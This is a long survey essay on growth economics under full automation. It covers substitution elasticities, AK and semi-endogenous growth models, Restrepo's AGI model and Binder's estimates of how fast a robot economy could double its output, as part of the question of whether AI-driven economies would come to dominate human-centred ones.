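# Whether long-run economic growth favours AI-driven economies over human-centred ones

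## The argument, and why growth has depended on people so far

In an AI-driven economy, AI and machines do the work that growth depends on and make most decisions about production and investment. In a human-centred economy, human work, decisions and wants still determine what firms produce and who gains. Every large economy today is human-centred, with people doing most of the producing and buying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP.

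Some economists and AI researchers think this arrangement could lose out, and through nothing more dramatic than compound growth. An economy that runs on machines could expand as fast as it could build machines. One that runs on people has to wait for people. If the gap in growth rates lasted long enough, the machine economy would make up nearly the whole, and whatever still ran on human work would be a small part of it. The argument has five premises:

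1. Output can grow without human work.
2. Once it can, it grows faster than it does now.
3. Faster growth brings a dominant share of output and resources.
4. Those who hold back cannot protect themselves from those who do not.
5. People lose power once growth no longer needs them.

Different authors defend different parts of this argument. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the growth models on the subject and find it a robust result that growth would rise dramatically and labour's share of income would fall if machines did all production, including the production of more machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The world economy's last doubling before 2020 took about nineteen years. *The AI Industrial Explosion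 Part 2 Transition Dynamics* links fast growth to dominance through a scenario in which investors divert some output into factories where robots build robots. That sector reinvests everything it makes, and once it is large enough it dominates the economy.

Kulveit and colleagues supply the last two premises. They expect firms and governments that resist replacing people to lose ground to those that replace them. They also think economies and states have served human interests largely because neither could run without human participation. There are loose historical precedents, such as farmers displacing foragers.

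Some of the premises could be true while others are false. Someone can accept that a robot economy would grow very fast but deny that it would crowd out its neighbours. A country's citizens can also get richer every year while its share of world output shrinks to almost nothing, so even if the first three premises are all true, what happens to people remains an open question.

### Four meanings of "human-centred"

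The question is difficult partly because "human-centred" can refer to who does the work, who makes the decisions, who owns the productive assets, or whose wants the output serves. At present the economy is human-centred in all four senses, and they are connected. Someone who buys a coffee can usually afford it because she does useful work, and the coffee exists because other people worked, invested and made choices along the supply chain.

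A hypothetical island country of a million people automates everything. A public fund owns every factory and data centre, and each citizen holds an equal share that nobody can sell. No one has a job. AI systems run the firms and choose the investments because they do it better than any human board. The fund pays out half its profits, which the citizens spend on houses, travel and medicine. People in this country no longer do the work or make the decisions, but they still own the economy, and its output still serves their wants.

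Suppose the AI managers cut the payout to 1% of profits, correctly reasoning that the fund will grow faster. On paper the citizens get richer each year, but their ownership buys them very little because nearly everything the island makes is now more machinery. The citizens would have control without ownership if they had instead sold the whole fund to foreigners but kept a parliament with real authority over what the machines may build.

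Writers who worry about AI-driven growth often have only one of these losses in mind. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, focuses on ownership. He argues that without heavy taxes on capital, approximately everything would eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the moment of full automation, or to their heirs, and in particular to those among them who saved the most. That economy would still have human owners, but only a few. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) focuses on decisions. It describes a "Hollow Economy" in which output explodes while human agency decays, because automated systems pursue whatever is measurable and the gap between the measure and the intention widens. The economist Anton Korinek, in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, goes furthest, describing an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines",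 in which people have suffered all of these losses.

### Why more machines are not enough

Whether output can grow without people depends on why growth has required them so far, and growth theorists largely agree on the reason.

The theory starts from a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. The usual inputs are capital (machines, buildings, computers), labour (the hours people work) and technology (know-how). Productivity is the output that a given quantity of inputs yields. The labour share is the part of national income paid for human work; the rest goes to the owners of capital and natural resources.

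Capital accumulates when people put some output back into production. Each year's change in the capital stock is

ΔK = sY − δK

where Y is output, s is the reinvestment rate (the fraction of output people reinvest) and δ is the fraction of the stock that wears out. At first glance this looks like a machine for endless growth: more capital, more output, more reinvestment. In the standard model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, it runs down. With the number of workers and the state of technology constant, each new machine adds less than the one before, since the workers already have their hands full with the machines they have. Wear and tear keeps rising in proportion to the stock. Eventually all the reinvestment goes into replacing what breaks, and growth stops.

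How quickly returns to capital fall depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in capital per worker when wages rise 1% relative to the cost of capital. If relative wages rise 10% and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, σ is 0.5. When σ is below one, capital and labour are gross complements, and more capital lowers capital's share of income. When σ is above one, they are gross substitutes, and more capital raises that share.

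A small example shows how much hangs on this. Take the production function that most of this literature uses,

Y = [0.4·K^ρ + 0.6·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and start with one unit of capital, one of labour, and output scaled to 100, of which workers receive 60. Then add machines without adding workers.

| Machines | Output if σ = 0.5 | Owners' share | Output if σ = 2 | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
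| 1× | 100 | 40% | 100 | 40% |
| 4× | 143 | 14% | 196 | 57% |
| 100× | 166 | under 1% | 2,116 | 87% |

If machines and labour are complements, output cannot exceed 167, however many machines the economy builds, because labour is the bottleneck. Nearly all the income then goes to workers. If they are substitutes, output has no ceiling, and even at a hundred times the original stock, one more machine adds almost half as much as it did at the start. Workers' total pay in that case rises from 60 to 276, while their share of income falls from 60% to 13%. This is one reason to consider how much people earn separately from their share of total income.

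When σ is far enough above one, growth can continue without new technology. Raval (2019), in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?*, cites a proof by Olivier de La Grandville that capital and output then grow forever if the saving rate is above some threshold.

### Why new ideas have needed people too

If capital accumulation cannot sustain growth, something else must explain why people in rich countries produce so much more than their great-grandparents did. By the mid-twentieth century, economists had worked out that extra workers and factories could not account for the increase, because industrial countries got more out of each worker and machine in 1950 than in 1870. Solow's model attributes the difference to technology. In the model, long-run output per person grows at the same rate as technology, but the model does not explain where technology comes from.

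Later theorists, most notably Paul Romer, filled that gap by observing that only one factory can use a particular lathe at a time, but every factory can use the same improved lathe design. One idea can therefore raise output everywhere at once without having to be invented again.

But new ideas have to come from someone. In Charles Jones's 1995 "semi-endogenous" growth model, they come from researchers, and each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the last. In simplified form, the growth rate of technology is proportional to R/A^β, where R is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For steady growth, the number of researchers must grow β times as fast as technology. If β is 2, a research workforce growing 4% a year sustains 2% annual growth in technology. If the number of researchers stops growing,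 technology growth fades toward zero.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, thinks it about 75% likely that the steady growth of the past century is ultimately explained by a growing population, which supplied more researchers. He finds the rival theories less convincing because most of them produce steady growth only if some parameter takes one exact value. If the parameter is even slightly off, growth accelerates towards infinity or falls towards zero. A model by Pietro Peretto avoids this problem, he says, but implies that the number of firms should grow faster than the number of people. If the population explanation is right, growth in human-centred economies should slow this century, with or without competition from machines, because the United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal.

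*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) breaks down productivity growth in key US sectors and traces most of it to better machines. It estimates that the productivity of capital has risen at least five percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general productivity combined, though it calls these numbers very preliminary. People have improved more slowly than machines, but growth has still depended on them because they designed the better machines and did the tasks machines couldn't. For the same reason, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects growth to accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links", the tasks that hold back growth until they are automated.

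### The evidence that capital and labour have been complements

This argument depends on σ being below one. In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) pooled 2,419 estimates of σ from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They estimated a long-run value between 0.45 and 0.87 for the US economy as a whole.

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and arrived at a still lower value. The simple average is 0.9. But large, statistically significant estimates are more likely to be published than small or noisy ones, and correcting for this lowers the average to 0.5. Gechert and colleagues then give more weight to the methods they consider best, which lowers it to 0.3, with an upper confidence bound of 0.6. Knoblach and colleagues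 attribute the wide variation between studies mainly to how each one treats technical change, but Gechert and colleagues find that this makes little systematic difference. On the evidence of either review, a US value above one is unlikely.

Trammell also collects less direct evidence. Inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which would be odd if labour were not the scarce input. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. And frontier growth has been roughly steady, whereas each advance in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently if machines could already replace workers freely.

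The most famous dissenter, Thomas Piketty, predicted in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the owners of capital would take a growing share of income as growth slowed. In the long run, the ratio of capital to yearly output settles at the saving rate divided by the growth rate, so with 12% saving, a fall in growth from 3% to 1% raises capital from four times yearly output to twelve. This increases the owners' share of income only if σ is above one. If σ is below one, the return on capital falls proportionally more than the ratio rises, and their share shrinks. Piketty put σ at 1.3 to 1.6 because the capital ratio and the capital share had moved together in several rich countries, falling between 1910 and 1950 and rising between 1980 and 2010.

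Raval disputes this inference. Piketty's estimates of σ are net of depreciation. On the gross basis that most studies use, they become 1.7 to 2.1, compared with a median of 0.54 in the 44 estimates that Raval drew mostly from earlier surveys. A more serious problem is that one cannot infer σ from two series moving together without knowing how technology changed over the same period, because any value of σ can fit the data given a suitable history of technical change.

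Raval demonstrates this on US manufacturing from 1970 to 2010. The estimate is 1.9 if technical change is assumed to favour neither input, but 0.56 if it can favour one of them at a constant rate. The second figure is very imprecise (the confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 1.07), so aggregate data alone can't settle the question. Studies of individual firms and plants are more informative. They mostly give 0.4 to 0.5, which implies about 0.7 for US manufacturing as a whole after accounting for customers switching between producers.

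Piketty also measured capital at market value, so a rise in house prices counts as more capital. Rognlie (2016) found that the long-term increase in capital's net share of income in large rich countries came entirely from housing, so machines replacing workers did not cause it.

Some estimates of the elasticity are above one. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated 1.25 from differences across countries, and the method that gives 0.7 for US manufacturing gives 1.1 for India, where plants differ far more in how much machinery they use. Piketty defended his own figure only weakly. In remarks that Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* reproduced in 2015, he said that an elasticity slightly above one could explain the recent data, but that he found other explanations more plausible, including the decline of unions and globalisation.

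So capital and labour have very probably been complements, at least in the rich economies that dominate the data. It is much less clear what this implies about AI. Some modellers apply the existing estimates to AI. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a central σ of about 0.6, taken from the range that Knoblach and colleagues found. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) objects that an economy-wide elasticity combines too many kinds of capital to be informative about AI in particular. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) gives the same warning about one of the best-regarded estimates, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's 0.5 to 0.7.

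The warning seems right. These studies measured how well looms, trucks and office computers substituted for people when people still had to run them. The results are good evidence about why growth has needed workers, but poor evidence about machines that could run without people. Trammell fully accepts the standard account of the past but still thinks Piketty's world is coming, because robots and computers that removed the labour bottleneck would move the economy from one side of the table above to the other.

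### The long acceleration, and how it stopped

Steady growth looks like the exception over a longer span of history. In an analysis for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), David Roodman studied estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE. Estimated output rose from $1.6 billion a year, based on four million people living at subsistence on $400 each, to about $74 trillion in 2019. Growth was superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate itself kept rising. By Davidson's reading of the same data, yearly growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

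The leading explanation goes back to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and where food is scarce, more output means more people. Roodman uses an example to show why this loop speeds up. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, which raises each of the four from 2 to 6. Tripling both the technology and the other inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. If technology had stayed constant, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4, doubling each generation.

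Kremer tested whether more people mean more ideas by comparing populations that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If so, the larger populations should have advanced further. Across five such regions, the ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matches the ranking by initial population, which would happen by chance once in 120 tries. But five regions is a small sample, and Davidson notes that some of the order may have another explanation, since Eurasia probably had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia did.

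The smooth curve has other weaknesses. The ancient figures are educated guesses, and the scholars who compiled one widely used population series joked that they sometimes pulled numbers out of the sky. Most papers on very long-run growth instead describe a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution, with no steady climb before or after. Roodman's own checks lend this some support. When he fitted his model only to data from before 1820, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its projections. The next two data points, 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile, while all four since 1990 were low. The model therefore captures neither the suddenness of industrial growth nor the calm that followed.

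The demographic transition can explain why growth stopped accelerating. From about 1880, families in the industrialising countries began having fewer children as they grew richer. Higher output, which had previously increased the population, now raised incomes instead, which broke the feedback loop from output to population. Growth theory predicts that acceleration should end at about that point, because capital and technology alone have diminishing returns, and it did. Output per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the one real interruption. Growth in other rich countries has been less steady, but none shows the earlier acceleration.

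The earlier curve may not be a reliable guide to future growth. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They were joking about the date. Population growth peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and has since halved.

Davidson draws a different lesson from the same history. He argues that growth stopped accelerating because more output no longer led to more people, and that no such obstacle prevents output from being turned into more computers and robots. If AI systems could do what workers and researchers do, the feedback loop would resume, with more ideas raising output, more output funding more AI systems, and those systems producing more ideas. The argument depends mostly on that condition, and growth economists, including Pascual Restrepo, have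 begun to model what it would take to meet it.

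## How output could grow without human work

The simplest model of growth without workers leaves labour out of the production function. Output is then proportional to capital:

Y = AK

Here K is everything productive that an economy can build, including robots, power plants and computers, and A is the yearly output of one unit of it. Combining this with the equation for capital accumulation, ΔK = sY − δK, gives the growth rate of capital and therefore of output:

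g = sA − δ

Population does not appear in this formula. In Solow's model, growth slows because more and more machines share the same workers. In the model here, which economists call AK, machines can produce without workers, so the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first, and a constant reinvestment rate sustains a constant growth rate.

Growth still depends on how much people or firms reinvest. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) sets A at 0.5 and δ at 10%. With those values, an economy that reinvests 20% of its output only replaces the capital that wears out, so it doesn't grow. If it reinvests 30%, it grows 5% a year. The paper's simulated economy eventually grows 18% a year after full automation, which requires it to reinvest 56% of its output.

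### Early models of machine workers

Economists have known since at least David Ricardo in 1821 that machines might replace workers outright, but few had modelled the effect on growth before Hanson (2001) added machine workers to a standard growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In his model, labour is the sum of people and machines intelligent enough to replace them, and the price of computers halves every two years.

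In Hanson's model, machine workers at first cost more than they could earn, so investors build none, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors keep building machine workers until one earns no more than a computer put to any other use. From then on, the size of the human population has no effect on the growth rate. With parameter values that Hanson considers conservative, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%.

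Nearly all of this acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If the price stopped falling, Hanson's formula would give growth of little more than 4% even after machines had taken over the work. In his model, jobs that only people can do reduce growth but do not stop it. If such jobs account for 5% of output, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

Tasks that only people can do hold growth back much more in Aghion, Jones and Jones's model (*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, 2019). They assume that output requires many tasks, and that plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another. In one simulation, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so the automated share approaches 100% without reaching it. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because machine-made goods become very cheap while the few remaining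 human tasks stay essential and expensive.

If firms automate the last task too, the model becomes Y = AK. If technology also keeps improving, A rises and so does the growth rate. So if growth depends on the tasks still left to people, going from nearly full to full automation can change the outcome completely.

### Two ways to do every task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds his model around that condition. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on the AI company Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, starts from a world that has developed AGI, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. People or compute can do any task:

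X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of the task that gets done, and L and Q are the human labour and compute devoted to it. α is the number of units of compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. A task that nobody knows how to automate has an infinite α, and AGI makes every α finite. For physical tasks, Restrepo counts energy as part of Q and assumes that computers can control the necessary machines.

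AGI in this sense is a method for doing tasks with compute, and that compute could be used for other things. Firms may therefore leave a task to people even when they know how to automate it.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. A task is bottleneck work if output can grow without limit only if the amount of the task done, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. His examples include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics and science. A task is supplementary work if output can grow without limit while both of these stay bounded. He suggests hospitality, crafts, literature and perhaps academic economics as examples.

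He proves that compute eventually does some of every type of bottleneck work, although people may do some too. He first shows that output can grow without limit. If firms spread their compute evenly over all tasks, output would grow at least in proportion to compute, because each task can be done with a finite amount of compute. An efficient economy does at least as well as that.

Suppose that only people do some bottleneck task. The number of people is limited, so the amount of the task done cannot keep growing, and by the definition of a bottleneck, the value of one more unit must rise without limit. The compute needed to do the same work has a finite cost, which stops rising once AI methods have matured. Eventually an extra unit of the task is worth more than the compute costs, and firms automate it.

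An invented economy with 100 workers and two tasks, building and nursing, shows how this affects growth. Its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of building and nursing. One worker does one unit of either task, and one unit of compute does one unit of any task it can do. The table compares a world in which only people can nurse with one in which compute can do both tasks.

| Compute | Output if only people can nurse | Output if compute can do both | Labour share if compute can do both |
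|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,050 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 500,050 | 0.01% |

In the first row, the ability to automate nursing adds nothing because the economy already has the right balance of building and nursing. In the second row, an economy with only human nurses has so much building that one more unit of nursing is worth a hundred times as much as one more unit of building. Firms would immediately move compute into nursing if they could. If they can't, a hundred times more compute yields only ten times more output.

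When compute can do both tasks, each nurse frees one unit of compute for use elsewhere. The 100 workers are then worth exactly as much as 100 more units of compute, and output is half the sum of the two, ½(Q + 100). Restrepo shows that the same thing happens with any production function that has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output. If all work is bottleneck work, output converges to

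Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now the economy's total compute and H is the compute it would take to replace all the workers. Before full automation, compute and labour multiply each other, so each needs the other. Afterwards they simply add up. This is the AK model with a human term attached, and because that term stays constant while Q grows, output ends up growing at the same rate as compute.

Supplementary work that stays with people adds a constant amount to output. The work must be worth less than the compute needed to replace the people doing it, or firms would automate it. People could therefore keep running inns and making pots indefinitely without slowing growth.

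Restrepo argues that comparative advantage need not reserve any bottleneck tasks for people. In Ricardo's theory of trade, two countries gain by specialising even if one is better at everything, which might suggest that AI systems should do some bottleneck tasks and people the others. Restrepo's objection is that the AI "country" keeps growing while the human one does not, so dividing the tasks this way would give the economy more and more of the AI tasks and a fixed amount of the human ones. Standard trade theory allows for this case, since a large enough country produces both goods and sets their relative price.

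### How quickly the labour share could fall

In a competitive economy, each worker would earn at most the cost of the compute needed to replace her. Together, workers would therefore receive at most H/(Q + H) of national income. Total pay could still be higher than today, but it would stop growing with output.

Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second. If there are 5 billion workers and replacing each takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, the low end of his range, then H, the compute needed to replace them all, is 5 × 10²⁴ operations per second, or 5,000 times present capacity. If compute doubles every year, it overtakes H after a little more than twelve years, when the labour share can be at most half. After 19 years the labour share is at most about 1%.

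These numbers depend heavily on α. If replacing a worker takes 10¹⁸ operations per second, the top of Restrepo's range, the same fall takes 29 doublings. Each thousandfold increase in α beyond that adds about ten more. The range comes from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs, but AI software may need far more or far less than a brain to do the same job.

Yearly doubling is also faster than the historical growth Restrepo cites. World computing capacity grew about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and has grown roughly another thousandfold since. At those rates, 19 doublings would take about 35 to 50 years.

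The limit on the labour share also applies only once compute does all bottleneck work. Until then, workers could keep a large share however much compute there is, as in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues. How suddenly the share then falls depends on what was limiting automation. If compute is scarce, firms first automate the tasks in a worker's job that need the least compute, so the change is gradual. If compute is plentiful but know-how is missing, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Workers who earned a premium because only they could do an essential job would then lose it suddenly.

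### When compute also does the research

Restrepo extends the model to science using an equation much like the one in Jones's semi-endogenous model, where β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems can do all research tasks, the growth of compute determines how fast science advances, instead of the growth in the number of researchers.

In the long run, technology then grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β. Output depends on both technology and the compute used in production, so the two growth rates add up:

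growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows 30% a year and β is 3, technology grows 10% a year and output about 40%. Output would grow 30% with all compute in production, so automated science would make growth about a third faster. With all compute in research, output would grow only 10%. A β of 3 is roughly in line with the evidence. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use an estimate for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that corresponds to a β of about 3.1.

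Growth does not explode in this model because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Better technology raises output, but none of the extra output goes into making more chips. The model leaves out this step of the feedback loop that Davidson expects AI to restart, so its result is not evidence against an explosion.

When output does pay for compute, growth can accelerate under fairly weak assumptions. Using the Bloom estimate, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth would accelerate even if a 1% increase in capital raised output by only 0.7%. Korinek and Suh prove that output would reach infinity in finite time once machines did enough of the tasks in production and research. Their proof assumes that capital never wears out and that tasks substitute for each other fairly easily. Aghion and colleagues show that if tasks are strong complements, an explosion requires machines to do all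 of them. No real economy could reach infinite output, so these results only mean that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

### Whether compute can do every task

Restrepo's first premise is that every task can be done with a finite amount of compute. The obvious exceptions are tasks that people value because a person does them. In response, he gives the example of an AI therapist that matches the best human therapists, knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He doubts that many people would insist on a human instead. If they did, he says, one could treat the task as needing a large amount of compute, since enough extra quality could make up for the missing human touch.

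This is less convincing for sport, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper. People watch athletes partly to see human struggle and achievement, and more compute does not obviously provide a substitute. But *Discussion* also shows that Restrepo's premise is stronger than his conclusion requires. It is enough that compute can do some set of tasks whose expansion would let output grow without limit. As long as football is supplementary, output can keep growing without robot footballers.

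A more serious problem for the argument would be a bottleneck task that only humans can do. Restrepo's production function covers what people want as well as what firms can make, and its constant returns imply that people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they become. Thompson and colleagues object that richer people shift their spending towards things like healthcare, education and entertainment. Work that looks supplementary at today's incomes could therefore become much more important in a richer society.

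Korinek and Suh model what happens if the premise fails. They rank tasks by the compute needed to automate them and let the most demanding task that machines can do become exponentially harder over time. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, which seems plausible since the brain's computing capacity is finite, machines eventually pass it. If there is no maximum, some work always remains for people. Society might also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges, lawmakers and priests. The resulting four scenarios are:

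| Scenario | Work left to people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrinks by 1% a year but never runs out | Output grows about 2% a year and wages keep pace |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Wages collapse shortly before full automation; growth reaches 18% |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth reaches 18% |
| Bout of automation | Falls quickly, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

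The 5-year and 20-year figures come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, so they are illustrative. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) attributes the differences between the scenarios to how complex human tasks are and how fast AI advances.

Wages can collapse, as in the bout of automation, while people still have work that machines can't do. So few of these tasks remain that they don't occupy all the workers, and the rest have to compete with machines. As capital accumulates, workers for the remaining human tasks become scarce again and wages recover. A sudden fall in wages would therefore not prove that growth no longer needed people.

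An economy could grow fast and still need human work. Under Korinek and Suh's formulas, an economy that automated 5% of its remaining tasks each year, and never ran out of them, would eventually grow 10% a year. Wages would grow just as fast, because people would still be essential. Growth is slow in their business-as-usual scenario only because automation is slow.

Even if every α is finite, some could be too high to matter in practice. Thompson and colleagues gave the example of ARC-AGI-2, a test of whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar rules. In August 2025 the best system scored 16%, even though the cost per task had risen more than a thousandfold. The average person scored 62%. But by July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had recorded a score of 92.5%.

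Some systems that can do people's work would have to become far cheaper before firms chose them over people. Maja Svanberg and colleagues studied visual tasks that computers could already do, and estimated that employing people for some of them would still make economic sense for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Whether compute can keep growing

Compute cannot grow without limit, as the second premise assumes, but Restrepo's argument only requires compute to become very large. He cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, about 110 doublings from today, whereas the example above needed 19. In practice, the next few decades matter more than this eventual limit.

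Thompson and colleagues doubt that past growth will continue. The performance of ordinary microprocessors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The parallel chips that AI relies on have kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to hit the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, algorithmic improvements in language models were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware. But algorithms have theoretical limits too, and most of the progress over that period came from spending more on compute.

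If chips stopped improving, firms could still expand computing capacity by buying more of the same chips. Compute would then be ordinary capital, and its growth would depend on reinvestment, as in the AK model. For compute to keep growing, a data centre and the power plants and factories that support it would have to produce more than enough to replace themselves.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that if AI software became as efficient as the brain, an AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. Even if those prices fell no further, they find that an economy that reinvests 20% of its output could grow 30% a year. Korinek and Suh's values imply no growth at the same reinvestment rate. The gap arises partly because Erdil and Besiroglu treat wear and tear as negligible, but mostly because they expect a dollar's worth of AI workers to produce more. Output could therefore keep growing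 without human work if chip progress slowed, but not if returns on compute were low. Thompson and colleagues describe a case of low returns, in which AI remains too expensive for many tasks and investors stop adding compute.

Compute also requires things that nobody can manufacture. Restrepo's main model has no scarce inputs besides compute and human skill, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals to theirs. As capital grows, there are fewer minerals per unit of capital, so the return on capital falls until investors only replace what wears out. Growth then stops unless technology improves, even if machines can do every task.

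That point could be a long way off. If minerals account for 10% of output, as in Korinek and Suh's example, capital has to grow about a thousandfold before its return halves. But their formula assumes that extra machines can always partly make up for scarce minerals. A mineral with no substitute would stop growth much sooner. Korinek and Suh think it is hard to predict which inputs will matter most, but they mention rare earths for chips and, in the very long run, energy.

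## How fast a fully automated economy could expand

A fully automated economy can grow only as fast as its machines can build more machines. Government statistics contain most of the data needed to estimate that speed, and Binder based his forecast of roughly yearly doubling on them. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of a series he published in 2026, gives the full calculation. It assumes that machines can do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

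The calculation starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. For example, one entry gives the dollars of steel used to make a dollar's worth of cars. Binder uses tables for 398 industries and adds figures for how much equipment and building space each industry needs and how quickly these wear out.

With only one industry, the arithmetic is short. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of materials, wears out d dollars of equipment and takes b dollars of equipment to produce. Whatever remains after materials and repairs can become new equipment, so the fastest possible growth rate is

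g = (1 − a − d)/b

If a dollar of annual output requires 80 cents' worth of equipment, uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of equipment, the industry can grow 50% a year by reinvesting the remaining 40 cents. This calculation uses the AK growth model with measured rather than assumed values.

With 398 industries, a, d and b become tables of numbers, and the growth rate depends on the mix of industries. An economy made up mostly of hair salons, for example, can't expand quickly, however good the salons are. The highest growth rate an economy can sustain with the same production methods is called the Von Neumann growth rate. It is reached with the mix in which every industry grows at the same rate and all output goes back into production.

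Binder replaces the workers by adding two industries, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres, and charges every other industry for what it needs from them. A robot body costs $30,000 and runs almost around the clock, so it does the work of about four people. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replaces about 130 workers if matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second.

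If labour were free and factories ran day and night except during maintenance, the growth rate would be 0.85 a year. Paying for robots and compute would lower it to 0.79, so output would double every ten or eleven months. At today's factory hours, the rate would be 0.56 and doubling would take 15 months. Binder gets similar results from cruder data on 18 rich countries, including the United States, so the pattern doesn't seem to be peculiar to America. With free labour, doubling times in these countries range from 1.0 to 1.8 years, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he distrusts.

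In the fast-growing economy, machinery would rise from 1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital, because there would be no one to staff extra factories.

The cost of compute could overturn this result. If robots and compute both cost ten times as much, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46, which is still very fast. But Restrepo's range for the compute needed to replace a worker extends to 10¹⁸ operations per second, a thousand times Binder's figure. Replacing a worker would then take about $3.3 million of data centre instead of $3,300, or nearly fifty times the $70,000 that Binder counts as a worker's annual cost. At that price, rapid growth would not be possible until compute became cheaper.

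### Mines, power plants and building sites

Binder then adds the things that would slow the machines down. In the table, each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Cost added | Growth rate at today's hours | Growth rate around the clock | Doubling time around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and compute | 0.56 | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
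| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months |

Rapid growth forces miners to dig worse ore. Typical copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital means mining about as much copper as has ever been mined. Binder estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne in an economy twice today's size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times the size. But metal mining is such a small part of the economy that poorer ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

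If the economy grew to ten times its present size, however, miners would be digging ore with about 0.15% copper. At around 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, so this need not stop growth, but it does mean Binder's rates apply to the first three or four doublings, not to decades of growth.

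Energy is a bigger problem. People have already extracted roughly half of all recoverable oil, and building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the rest. Coal is plentiful, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. At costs projected for 2030, running everything on nuclear power would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.50, and solar power with four hours of battery storage would lower it to 0.45. The table above includes only a smaller reduction. The solar figure is probably too high, since the 0.79 rate depends on factories running all night, and four hours of storage won't power them for that long.

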